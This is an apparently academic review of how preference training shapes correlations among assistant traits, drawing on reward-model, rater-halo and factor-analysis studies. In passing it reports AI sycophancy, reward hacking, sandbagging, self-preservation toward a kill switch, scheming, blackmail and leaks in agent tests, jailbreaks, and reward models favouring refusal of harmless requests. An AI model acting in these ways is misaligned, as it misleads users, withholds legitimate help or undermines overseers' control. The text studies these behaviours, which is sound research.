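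Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact rule for any strength of optimisation. The change in a behaviour equals its covariance with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers, divided by the average of exp(r/β). They tested the direction of the change on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they compared the average reward of 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. They then sampled N answers from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. Larger values of N produced more agreement on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less where correction did.

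Selecting the best of N answers does not change the network's weights, so this tests reward selection, not training. Selection is still a reasonable stand-in for the tilting formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that best-of-N selection and exponential tilting give the same relationship between the number of preference comparisons used and the gain in true quality.

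Full preference training has also moved rewarded traits in different directions. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025), training on general helpfulness and harmlessness data made models better at recognising immoral acts but less truthful. However, much of the loss of truthfulness came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### A factor across models without a merger

Optimising one reward can create a general factor across models even if the correlations between traits within each model do not change. If many developers start from similar models and apply different doses of the same reward, each model's average traits move by its dose times Σw. The models then differ mainly along one direction, and those given a larger dose score higher on every trait for which Σw is positive.

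In the example with a correlation of +0.3, a model that gets dose t moves by t × (1.06, 0.50). Let the doses have a standard deviation of 1 across developers, and add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each trait average. Across models, the covariance of helpfulness and honesty is then 1.06 × 0.50 = 0.53, and the variances are 1.06² + 0.25 = 1.37 and 0.50² + 0.25 = 0.50. The correlation is

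r = 0.53 / √(1.37 × 0.50) ≈ 0.64,

while among the answers of each single model it is still 0.30. If the developers' practice converged and the spread of doses halved, the correlation across models would drop to 0.33, with no change in how any one model's traits hang together.

With twenty traits instead of two, differences in dose would still produce a single component, apart from noise. Petrova and Burden's 24 finished models could therefore show a large first component for this reason alone. Whether that component can be called a good-assistant factor depends on the signs of the entries in Σw. If helpfulness and harmlessness correlate at −0.3 in the starting model, the same spread of doses gives a correlation of −0.17 across models, because a higher dose makes a model more helpful and slightly less harmless.

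Developers can also differ in the direction of the reward, meaning the relative weights in w. If one developer uses w = (1, 0.2) and another uses w = (0.2, 1), and both start from a correlation of +0.3 and apply the same dose, their models move by (1.06, 0.50) and (0.50, 1.06). The more helpful model is then the less honest of the two. When both dose and direction vary, the data contain two components.

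Developers can easily move traits in different directions. *Safe RLHF* (2023) tested seven fixed ratios of helpfulness to harmlessness, from 0.01 to 100, and the ratios at either end improved one objective at the other's expense. Developers also don't have to retrain a model for every ratio. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) describes training one model per objective and mixing their next-word predictions according to chosen weights.

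The two components may still differ in size. Suppose developers choose the weights for helpfulness and honesty independently and with the same spread, so their choices don't favour a common dimension. The starting correlation of +0.3 multiplies differences by 1.3 along the direction where both traits rise, and by 0.7 along the direction where one rises and the other falls. Squaring these factors gives variances of 1.69 and 0.49, so the first component accounts for 78 per cent of the variance and the correlation across models is 0.55. A strong common dimension among finished assistants could therefore come from correlations that the starting models already had, amplified by training with different rewards.

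Pooling answers to many prompts can have a similar effect within a single model. A reward model may separate good answers from bad ones sharply on one prompt and barely at all on another, so each prompt in effect gets a different dose. If those doses have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the correlation between helpfulness and honesty is 0.51 in the pooled answers but still 0.30 among the answers to any one prompt.

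### Rewards that change the correlation

A reward changes the correlation within a model only if it is curved, that is, if the value of one trait depends on its own level or on the level of another. Consider a rater who is satisfied once an answer is good enough overall. A simple version is a reward that peaks when the sum of two traits reaches a target of 3:

r = −½ (x₁ + x₂ − 3)².

If two independent traits start with variance 1 and β = 1, the covariance after training is (I + aaᵀ)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and a = (1, 1). Each trait then has variance 2/3 and their covariance is −1/3, so their correlation is −0.5. An answer that is already very helpful gains little reward from more honesty, so some of the model's answers reach the target mainly through helpfulness and others mainly through honesty. This reward falls beyond the target, whereas a satisfied rater would be indifferent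 to any further improvement, but the traits compensate for each other in the same way.

Traits that start out positively correlated can end up negatively correlated in this way. A starting correlation of +0.3 becomes −0.32 under the same reward. For a different class of generative models, *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) derives the one-trait version, in which a reward for being close to a target moves the mean towards the target and shrinks the variance.

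The opposite result requires raters who dislike imbalance, for instance because they reject a helpful answer over one lie. Adding a penalty for the gap between two traits gives

r = x₁ + x₂ − ½ (x₁ − x₂)²,

and the correlation becomes +0.5. The table compares the three kinds of reward for traits that start out independent, with β = 1.

| Reward | Average rise in each trait | Variance of each trait | Correlation within the model |
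|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two traits | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum close to a target of 3 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.5 |
| Sum, with a penalty for imbalance | 1 | 0.67 | +0.5 |

All three rewards raise both traits by exactly one standard deviation, so a study of average scores could not tell them apart. Measuring the variance as well would not separate satisfied raters from those who dislike imbalance. Only the correlation between the traits distinguishes these two groups, because it moves in opposite directions for them.

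The merger claim therefore depends more on how the preference signal combines qualities than on its being a single number. Raters who excuse a small inaccuracy in a charming answer push the correlation between traits down, and raters who reject an answer for one serious flaw push it up.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes that the trait scores follow a normal distribution, the reward depends only on the listed traits, optimisation reaches its optimum, and the policy can freely change its answers to each prompt.

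The normality assumption fails when a few unusual answers have very high rewards. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake and half correct it. Every correction has a reward of 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers have a reward of 0, but one in ten has a reward of 4 because it is warmly written. Agreement has the lower average reward, 0.4, and light optimisation (β = 5) reduces its share of answers from 50 to 48 per cent. Stronger optimisation (β = 1) makes the few warm answers much more common, and agreement's share rises to 70 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur. A trait may therefore improve early in training and get worse later, even if the reward stays the same.

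The covariances also change during training, because the model's answers change. In one of Lu and Jiang's experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained jointly on accuracy, clarity and conciseness in mathematics reached an accuracy of 0.50 and then fell to 0.36. The covariance of accuracy with the combined reward was negative on almost no prompts, so the rule for small steps did not predict the drop. The joint reward still largely caused it, since the same model trained on accuracy alone ended at 0.535.

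Shared weights are a more serious problem for the derivation. The formula treats the answers to each prompt as separately adjustable, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to be courteous in customer service may change how it handles a medical question. Lu and Jiang found that, under the same procedure, accuracy suffered in most runs on two Qwen2.5 models, while Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved on all three objectives with most training methods. They attribute this partly to the networks' internal structure, which affects whether updates from different parts of an answer reinforce or cancel one another.

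Shared parameters could make traits strengthen together even under a reward that just adds them up. If a network represents honesty and courtesy partly through the same internal features, an update that strengthens one also strengthens the other in situations where it was not rewarded. The formula cannot predict this or rule it out because it does not model the network.

In reward hacking, a model raises its reward without getting better at what people wanted, so the reward no longer tracks the traits. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and were less often right on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting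 levels.

One plausible explanation for the change in confidence is that length and hedging covary. Hedges take up words, so a penalty on length also removes them. A researcher who had written down weights only for length and quality would have missed this change. Lamparth and colleagues also warn about inferring weights from preference data. Two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, because optimisation responds to how much the rewards differ as well as to which answer scores higher.

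### Predictions that an experiment could test

A clean test would train several copies of one SFT model on the same reward, each with a different value of β. Before training, the researcher would score a sample of the SFT model's answers on every trait and compute each trait's covariance with the reward.

If the reward is close to a weighted sum, the copies' average traits should lie along the line these covariances predict, at distances proportional to 1/β. A trait with a negative covariance should get worse. Correlations among answers to the same prompt should stay the same at every dose, even as the copies' averages become almost perfectly correlated.

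If raters penalise imbalance, the correlations within each copy should rise with the dose, from 0.33 at β = 2 to 0.5 at β = 1 and 0.67 at β = 0.5 in the table's example. If raters are satisfied once an answer is good enough overall, the same doses should give correlations of −0.33, −0.5 and −0.67. A reward model trained on the raters' choices should already show which applies. Regressing its scores on two trait scores and their product gives a positive weight on the product if raters dislike imbalance, and a negative one if they let one quality make up for another.

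If correlations within a model rose under a reward without such curvature, the likely cause would be the network itself, particularly its shared parameters. Training copies with different reward weights at the same β would help confirm this. Under the formula, changing these weights changes which traits rise. But if the network had fused honesty with helpfulness, both would rise whichever one the raters rewarded, and by more than their starting covariance predicts.

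## What reward models and preference raters actually reward

A reward model gives each answer a single score, which does not show how the model combines the answer's qualities. Researchers can investigate this by regressing the score on labelled attributes, rewriting an answer to change one attribute, probing the model's internal activity, or training separate reward models on separate objectives. How human raters and LLM judges combine these qualities also matters, because reward models learn from their choices.

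### Regressing the score and rewriting the answer

In *SEAL* (2024), Manon Revel and colleagues labelled the answers in a preference dataset for desired and undesired features, then regressed a reward model's scores on the labels. They called the coefficients "feature imprints". The desired features left clear imprints, but the scores also responded to undesired ones.

Such a regression gives misleading weights when it leaves out an attribute that correlates with the ones it includes. In the earlier example, honesty has a weight of 0.2 and correlates at 0.3 with helpfulness, which is rewarded more heavily. Regressing the reward on honesty alone gives 0.50, two and a half times the true weight. But 0.50 is also the rise in honesty that the covariance rule predicts, so a regression that gets a reward model's weights wrong can still predict the effect of training.

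To isolate an attribute's direct effect on reward, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (*RATE*, 2025) asked GPT-4o to rewrite each answer so that one attribute flipped, such as positive to negative sentiment, and everything else stayed the same. But GPT-4o also fixes typos and tidies the prose. They therefore had it rewrite each new version to restore the original attribute, and compared the rewards of the two rewritten texts. Both have been tidied, so the effect of tidying on the reward cancels out on average.

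They checked the method on film reviews by adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should not affect its reward, so the true effect was close to zero. The plain comparison of average rewards and the single rewrite both showed a penalty for starting with a vowel, which grew with the number of typos. The double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

On several leading reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Good answers in a dataset tend to be longer, more detailed and more helpful all at once, so the plain comparison's estimate for each attribute includes some of the effect of the others. A researcher relying on it would conclude that the reward model strongly rewarded several qualities when it might be responding mainly to one.

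Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives an unbiased estimate if GPT-4o's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the reward without interacting with the chosen attribute. The method may also work when these conditions fail, since they are sufficient but not necessary. But the estimate is an average effect, which cannot show whether raters penalise imbalance or let one quality make up for another. Researchers could use the method to test this by flipping honesty separately in helpful and unhelpful answers. If honesty raised the reward more in the helpful answers, the reward would be curved in the way that strengthens correlations.

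### What a reward model encodes

A typical reward model computes its score by adding up many internal activations with fixed weights. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what else those activations contain. They froze each reward model and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict labels for six qualities from the activations: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The labels for the other five qualities came from HelpSteer, which scores every answer separately on each quality. The benchmark had an easy version with two labels per quality and a hard version with three.

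Preference training improved accuracy on some probes more than others. One of the best reward models, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 67.0 per cent on the hard version, against 62.0 per cent for the baseline built on the same Llama model. Its accuracy rose by 11.7 points on harmlessness, 7.7 on helpfulness and 5.0 on correctness, but by only 1.0 on coherence and 1.1 on verbosity. No reward model ranked high on all six qualities. Huo and colleagues suggest that the preference data may concentrate on some qualities, or that training on a single score may fail to balance them.

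Some of the benchmark's scores are weak evidence about the reward models. On the easy version, five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters all scored 90.9 per cent on complexity, the score a probe would get by always giving the more common label. Differences in rank on complexity are therefore mostly noise.

Even accurate probes do not show whether the reward model merges these qualities, because they show that information is present in the activations, not that the reward uses it. All six probes could also be accurate if the qualities were merged. If helpful answers also tend to be correct and coherent, probes for all three could rely on the same general quality signal. Comparing the directions the probes learned would help settle this, since matching directions would mean that the reward model treats the qualities as one.

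Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs and used each one to train an 8-billion-parameter assistant by reinforcement learning. For every quality, the probe's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the resulting assistant beat its starting version on that quality. But the ten reward models differed mainly in how much training data they had and which of two Llama models they started from. More data would improve every probe and every assistant together, so these correlations do not show that the qualities have separate effects.

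### Helpfulness against harmlessness on a leaderboard

Early comparisons of finished reward models showed a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on more than 18,000 pairs of answers, covering 37 kinds of request for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Some were dedicated reward models and others were general chatbots acting as judges. Among the ten best, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings correlated at −0.57. For instance, Eurus-RM-7B picked the better answer in 82 per cent of the helpfulness pairs but 69 per cent of the harmlessness pairs, while Starling-RM-34B scored 77 and 80 per cent.

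Part of that negative correlation probably comes from looking only at the ten best models, because a model that is weak on one objective reaches the top ten only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models on the leaderboard, accuracy on helpfulness pairs and accuracy on harmlessness pairs correlate at about +0.70, because the weak models are weak at both. The same table can therefore support either a general factor of reward-model quality or a trade-off, depending on which models the researcher includes.

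### Reward models trained on one objective at a time

A better test keeps the starting model fixed and changes only the objective. Tanwar and Atanasova did this with HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic divided into helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They started with six small base models, three versions of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained a helpful reward model, a harmless one, and a mixed one that learned from both kinds of comparison from each base model. They used three random seeds for each combination, which gave 54 reward models.

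On held-out comparisons of the kind they had trained on, the helpful models scored 69 to 75 per cent, the harmless models 70 to 74 per cent, and the mixed models 64 to 73 per cent. For the smallest SmolLM2, the mixed model scored about six points below the average of the helpful and harmless models trained from the same starting model. For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the gap was about one point. Limited capacity may therefore explain some of the interference, although the gap was also about six points for the largest GPT-2.

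Tanwar and Atanasova then ran all the models on public benchmarks. The table gives average accuracies on tests where the reward model chooses between two answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Test | Helpful model | Harmless model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Refusing offensive requests | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Answering harmless requests that sound alarming | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
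| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Hard) | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| Trick comparisons written by hand (LLMBar) | 20.7% | 65.5% | 20.9% |
| Trick comparisons built from similar prompts (LLMBar) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

The helpful model almost never gave the higher score to the refusal of a dangerous request. The harmless model almost always did, but it also favoured refusing requests that only sounded alarming. Neither had learned to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. The mixed model did better, favouring an answer to most of the harmless requests and a refusal of most of the offensive ones, but it still failed on most of the dangerous ones.

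The harmless model's lead in the last two rows is surprising because LLMBar measures helpfulness. In its adversarial comparisons, the wrong answer looks helpful but does not do what the user asked. The harmless model also led on two other adversarial LLMBar sets and on a test of staying on topic. It led by a few points on tests of factual accuracy and following precise instructions. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers.

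The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that harmlessness training may have reversed the model's tendency to favour answers that look helpful without teaching it to recognise when those answers are wrong. The accuracies of the two specialists add up to between 86 and 118 per cent in every row, and they would add up to exactly 100 if the two always made opposite choices. The harmless model scored 15.9 per cent on ordinary instructions, so it usually rated the worse answer higher. A reward model that gives lower scores to answers that look full and obliging would fail there and succeed on LLMBar's trick comparisons, where the obliging answer is wrong. On LLMBar's ordinary comparisons, the harmless model dropped to 44 per cent, again below chance.

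The same pattern affects the study's measure of interference, behavioural retention, which is the share of answers judged correctly by at least one specialist that the mixed model also judged correctly. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests. But when two specialists make opposite choices, one of them is right on nearly every pair, so retention is close to the mixed model's own accuracy. On LLMBar's comparisons built from similar prompts, for example, retention was 0.24 and accuracy 21 per cent. The low value there shows that the mixed model sided with the helpful model, and it could not have agreed with both.

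Evidence from inside the networks is harder to dismiss. Tanwar and Atanasova identified the most active tenth of the neurons in each specialist model. Switching off those neurons in the harmless model lowered its harmlessness accuracy by about 12 points and slightly raised its helpfulness accuracy. Switching them off in the helpful model lowered its helpfulness accuracy by 7 points and raised its harmlessness accuracy by about 5. The two sets of neurons overlapped by 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for neurons drawn at random from the same layers.

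They then switched off only the shared neurons in the mixed model, which lowered its performance by 10 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. Removing the neurons found in only one specialist lowered it by about a point or less. They also copied the activations of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. On harmlessness tests, the two sets of activations usually moved accuracy in opposite directions, with an agreement score of −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, the score was close to zero. So the objectives share neurons, as the merger claim requires, but use them for opposite purposes, at least when the question is whether to refuse.

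The mixed models also gave scores closer to zero, even when they ranked the answers correctly. Smaller differences in reward weaken preference optimisation at the same β, so combining conflicting data can reduce how much training changes a model as well as alter the direction of the change. These are small models trained on a dataset from 2022, and larger reward models may separate the objectives better.

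### How raters weigh qualities

A reward model learns some of its priorities from the raters. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the qualities a judge detects in two answers from how much each quality affects its verdict. They gave 21 LLM judges 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and asked for an overall winner. In separate queries, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness or detail. They asked each attribute question twice, swapping the order of the answers, and used only consistent replies in the main comparison.

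Among the 19 judges without a severe bias towards one position, two judges who chose the same winner agreed on 91.9 per cent of attribute comparisons, and two who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9 per cent. In one case, the judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about exercising at home, but all 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent reply found the other more insightful.

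This agreement limits how much a judge's overall impression can have influenced its ratings of separate attributes. If judges rated their preferred answer higher on every attribute, those with opposite favourites would disagree about the attributes too. But agreement was much lower on some of the most important attributes. When the judges chose different winners, they agreed on 91.5 per cent of comparisons of harmfulness, but only 64.2 per cent of those of factual accuracy and 66.0 per cent of those of final-answer correctness. Either the judges' overall preferences influenced their ratings of accuracy, or they chose different winners because they disagreed about accuracy.

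Seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 cases that had divided the LLM judges. They agreed on the winner 57.6 per cent of the time and on attributes 92.8 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues chose those cases by hand, so the figures show that people can agree on attributes while disagreeing on the winner, but not how often this happens.

Cao and colleagues measured each judge's priorities by fitting a logistic regression that predicted its verdicts from its attribute comparisons. The weights were stable within each judge, with reliabilities above 0.91, but correlated at only 0.61 on average between pairs of judges. Gemma-4-31B put more weight on following instructions than on correctness, while Gemma-3-27B put more weight on empathy than on correctness. The reference labels also differed between datasets, with more verbose answers tending to win in Nectar and lose in PPE Best-of-K.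 Developers who use different judges or datasets are therefore optimising in partly different directions, which would add a second component to the differences among their models.

The regression predicted about 82 per cent of verdicts, so a weighted sum describes the judges fairly well, though they may still have nonlinear preferences, which would change correlations within a model. When Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to match each dataset's labels, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent. Fine-tuning a judge on all the labels did even better for three of the four models they tested, perhaps because it can capture interactions between attributes or weights that depend on the request. Cao and colleagues suggest modelling these effects as a next step.

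### Why correlated ratings are not yet halo

Datasets such as HelpSteer, which rate each answer on several qualities, allow a more direct test of whether raters blend those qualities. But wrong answers are usually unhelpful, so scores for helpfulness and correctness would correlate even if raters judged each accurately. A high correlation between them is therefore not enough to show that raters blend the two.

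Suppose the true correlation between two qualities is ρ and each has a variance of 1. The rater adds the same overall impression, with variance v, to both scores. Without other noise, the scores then correlate at

r = (ρ + v) / (1 + v).

Suppose two qualities each have variance 1 and a true correlation of 0.4. If a rater's overall impression adds the same error, with variance 0.5, to both scores, the observed correlation is (0.4 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.60. A true correlation of 0.6 with no halo gives the same observed correlation, so the two cases can't be distinguished using one rater's scores alone.

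A second rater can distinguish halo from a real correlation between helpfulness and correctness, if the two raters' impressions are independent. The test correlates one rater's helpfulness scores with the other's correctness scores. The correlation stays at 0.60 without halo but drops to 0.4 / 1.5 = 0.27 with it, because the two scores no longer share an impression. Anusic and colleagues used the same logic on Big Five ratings. If the same fluent prose impresses both raters, the shared impression still raises the correlation and looks like real quality.

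### Halo among LLM essay judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied a more elaborate version of this idea to 12 LLM judges, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection. The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's ENEM exam on its five official competencies, three times each. A many-facet Rasch model predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. Sunkavalli measured a judge's halo as the average correlation between competencies in the part of its scores that the model failed to predict.

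In the raw scores, the average correlation between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. Most of this reflected ordinary ability, since good writers tend to be good at several things. After correcting for this, the mean halo was 0.264, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49. An LLM judge's score on one competency therefore does seem to influence its scores on others, but much less than the raw correlations suggest.

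Sunkavalli's planned comparison of LLM judges with human raters used two sets of English school essays from another dataset, ASAP. Trained raters showed a halo of 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The LLM judges' halo exceeded the raters' pooled average of 0.148 by slightly more than the planned margin. But the competencies, languages and essays differed between the human and LLM ratings.

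After an independent review pointed out this problem, Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and analyzed all the scores in one statistical model, which reversed the result. On the first set, the judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, and the two human raters were at 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the judges ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, and the human raters were at 0.53 and 0.59. He considers the comparison with people unresolved.

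The halo in the human ratings rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 between the two analyses, although the ratings themselves had not changed. This is probably partly because the Rasch model estimates an essay's quality from all the raters together. With 11 LLM judges and two people, that estimate mostly reflects the LLMs' ratings. If a person rates an essay higher overall than the LLMs do, all of that person's scores for it are above the model's predictions, and the method counts this as halo. Conversely, an impression that all the judges shared would count as quality and not appear in the halo figure. A value of 0.264 is therefore meaningful only for that panel, those essays and that statistical model.

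Halo also depends on how a judge gives its scores. When six of the cheaper models scored each of the five competencies in a separate query instead of all in one reply, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with declines in five of the six. Cao and colleagues asked about each attribute separately, which may be one reason their judges' verdicts were so distinct from their attribute judgments.

Applying the figure to preference training requires several assumptions. Essay judges score each competency, whereas many preference raters give only an overall choice, so there are no separate ratings for an impression to bias. Student essays also vary widely in quality, while two drafts from one assistant may be nearly equally good, which makes a superficial impression more likely to decide the choice. The essay competencies are also all aspects of good writing, and none of them conflicts with the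 others in the way that refusing a request conflicts with fulfilling it.

### Blended ratings of conflicting qualities

Raters can blend qualities together even though reward models trade helpfulness against harmlessness. When a user wants a letter about a deposit, one draft can be more accurate, clearer and more courteous than another, and a rater can prefer it without weighing each quality separately. When the user asks for the landlord's home address, the answer that supplies it is more helpful but also more harmful, so a rater has to choose between the two qualities however strong the halo is. The mixed reward models show the effects of such choices. The weight that the reward gives each quality therefore depends on the request. Qualities that usually occur together in ordinary answers are the best candidates for a common factor, and willingness to refuse is a poor one.

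Halo can also hide a conflict between qualities. If helpfulness and harmlessness correlate at −0.3 and a rater adds the same impression, with a variance of 0.5, to both scores, the ratings correlate at (−0.3 + 0.5) / 1.5 = +0.13. This would look like a weak good-assistant factor in the preference data. But training acts on the model's real answers, where the correlation is still −0.3, so harmlessness can fall as in the earlier example even though the raters' scores were positively correlated.

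## Comparing finished assistants with one another

Petrova and Burden compared finished assistants and found one dominant component. Other researchers, using safety benchmarks, questionnaires and records of agents at work, have found between zero and six common factors.

### Thirty-seven behaviours under pressure

Petrova and Burden sorted their 37 behaviours into six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) and scheming (pursuing hidden goals). They generated some scenarios with two automated tools, which people then reviewed, and wrote others by hand. In one scenario, a model fails if it gives in to the user without new evidence. The user wants help polishing the finances of a subscription business that spends $150 to win each customer and earns $60 from them. If the model points out the loss, the user replies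 that WeWork and Uber lost money too. If the model still objects, the user mentions raising $2 million for an earlier company.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored every conversation against criteria written for that scenario. Across the 24 models, the average correlation between two behaviours was 0.540, and 95.3 per cent of the correlations were positive. The first principal component accounted for 60.2 per cent of the variance and the second for 7.8 per cent. In the parallel analysis, the first eigenvalue was 22.28 against a threshold of 5.34, and no later eigenvalue exceeded its threshold. The second component is too small for the data to consist of two unrelated clusters, as they do in Revelle and Wilt's artificial example.

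The loadings, which are the correlations between each behaviour and the first component, were positive for 36 of the 37 behaviours. Those 36 ranged from 0.232 for avoiding sandbagging (underperforming on purpose in tests) to 0.963 for avoiding strategic deception. The sandbagging loading may be low because nearly all the models scored close to 5 on that behaviour, which left little variation between them.

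The exception was self-preservation, with a loading of −0.113. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that models high on the general factor are less inclined to preserve themselves, but their scoring rules imply the opposite. In a scenario about a kill switch, a model earns a 5 for wanting to keep the switch, so a negative loading means that the generally better-behaved models supported it slightly less. But with 24 models, a correlation of this size has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.49 to 0.30, so self-preservation may be unrelated to the rest.

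### How much 24 models can show

Petrova and Burden acknowledge that 24 models are too few for 37 behaviours, but they argue that the factor is robust because several indicators agree. They cite the positive correlations, the large first component, the parallel analysis and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978. These indicators are not independent. For k standardised traits with an average correlation r,

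α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) = (37 × 0.54) / (1 + 36 × 0.54) = 0.978.

The indicators are largely the same finding expressed in different ways. The average correlation and the number of behaviours determine alpha, and with 37 behaviours even an average correlation of 0.2 would give an alpha of 0.90. The observed average correlation of 0.54 also guarantees a first eigenvalue of at least 1 + 36 × 0.54 = 20.4, or 55 per cent of the variance.

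The 24 models are also not independent, because they come from nine developers and a developer's training choices can affect all its models. Anthropic's three models all finished in the top four, and Mistral's three took the bottom three places. The effective sample size may therefore be smaller than 24. The first component is far too large to be noise, but the exact loadings could change considerably with a different set of models.

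The factor analysis also depends on a single judge. To check the judge, Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 conversations. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the people's average scores. The judge and the people often agreed that a conversation had gone badly but not on what had gone wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the criteria they selected had an overlap of 0.69 for good behaviours and only 0.11 for bad ones.

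A judge that relies on a general impression could produce this pattern and also inflate the correlations between behaviours. But the usual halo effect cannot occur here, because each conversation counts towards only one behaviour. The judge would have to be biased by something the model does in every conversation, such as using a careful tone.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescored about 450 of the conversations, and their scores correlated with Claude Opus 4.5's at 0.77 and 0.72. After correcting for how generously each judge scored, Opus favoured Claude models by only 0.01 points. This makes favouritism an unlikely explanation, but all three judges could still give higher scores to the same tone. Using one judge's scores for honesty and another's for safety would remove biases specific to one judge, but not biases they share.

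### The capability confound

More capable models may score better on many safety tests just because they understand the situation better. Petrova and Burden recount that in 2024 Ren and colleagues found strong correlations between many safety benchmarks and general capability. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for progress in capability that passes for progress in safety. But scores on MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and unethical conduct in text games, correlated negatively with capability. MASK, a later benchmark from an overlapping team, showed no correlation between honesty and capability.

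The problem matters for factor analysis because capability scores themselves tend to form a single factor, as they did in the analysis of 156 models described earlier. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found a single factor among 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between their general score and capability, which they measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index. This means the two share about 52 per cent of their variance. With only 19 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so the shared variance could be from 15 to 78 per cent.

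A rough calculation shows how much of the factor might survive an adjustment. Suppose every pair of behaviours correlates at 0.54 and capability relates to them only through the general factor. Each behaviour then correlates at √0.54 = 0.73 with the factor and at 0.73 × 0.72 = 0.53 with capability. Among equally capable models, two behaviours would correlate at

(0.54 − 0.53²) / (1 − 0.53²) = 0.36.

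The first component would explain 38 per cent of the variance instead of 55, so it would still be a substantial common dimension. The remaining correlation would be 0.50 at one end of the confidence interval and 0.21 at the other.

Even an exact adjustment for capability would be hard to interpret. Developers with strong models may also spend more on safety training, so the adjustment could also remove some of the effect of that training. The closed models in the sample averaged 4.05 and the open-weight models 3.41, a gap that Petrova and Burden attribute partly to investment in alignment. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, ranked seventh.

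In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the capability confound on agents, which are models that act through software tools. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers and measured capability with two knowledge tests. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 in a panel enlarged to 40. Its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, was +0.08 among 21 models and +0.34 among 41. Neither change between panels was statistically clear, but more capable models did not score higher on every safety measure.

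The scoring rule can create or hide the confound. The R-Judge benchmark tests whether a model can sort records of agent behaviour into safe and unsafe. Scores that counted both kinds of record correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a knowledge test, while the share of safe records that a model recognised correlated at only 0.16. The AgentHarm benchmark measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm safety score among 18 models but recognised the smallest share of safe records on R-Judge.

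Wang and colleagues found no general safety factor in these 18 models. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, and parallel analysis kept no component. Eighteen models are too few to rule out a weak factor, and the benchmarks test quite different tasks. Small panels can also show spurious relationships. AgentHarm and R-Judge appeared to trade off among the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 among all 18. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

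### Similar training across developers

Another possible cause, according to Petrova and Burden, is that developers apply similar training to many objectives at once. This would produce correlations only if assistants differed in how much of this training they received, as with the doses of one reward discussed earlier, or in how well developers carried it out.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for such differences. After they adjusted safety ranks for capability, models from the same developer still resembled one another. The effect size for developer was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks, where 0 means no difference between developers. They did not measure how the models were trained, so they cannot say what the developers did differently.

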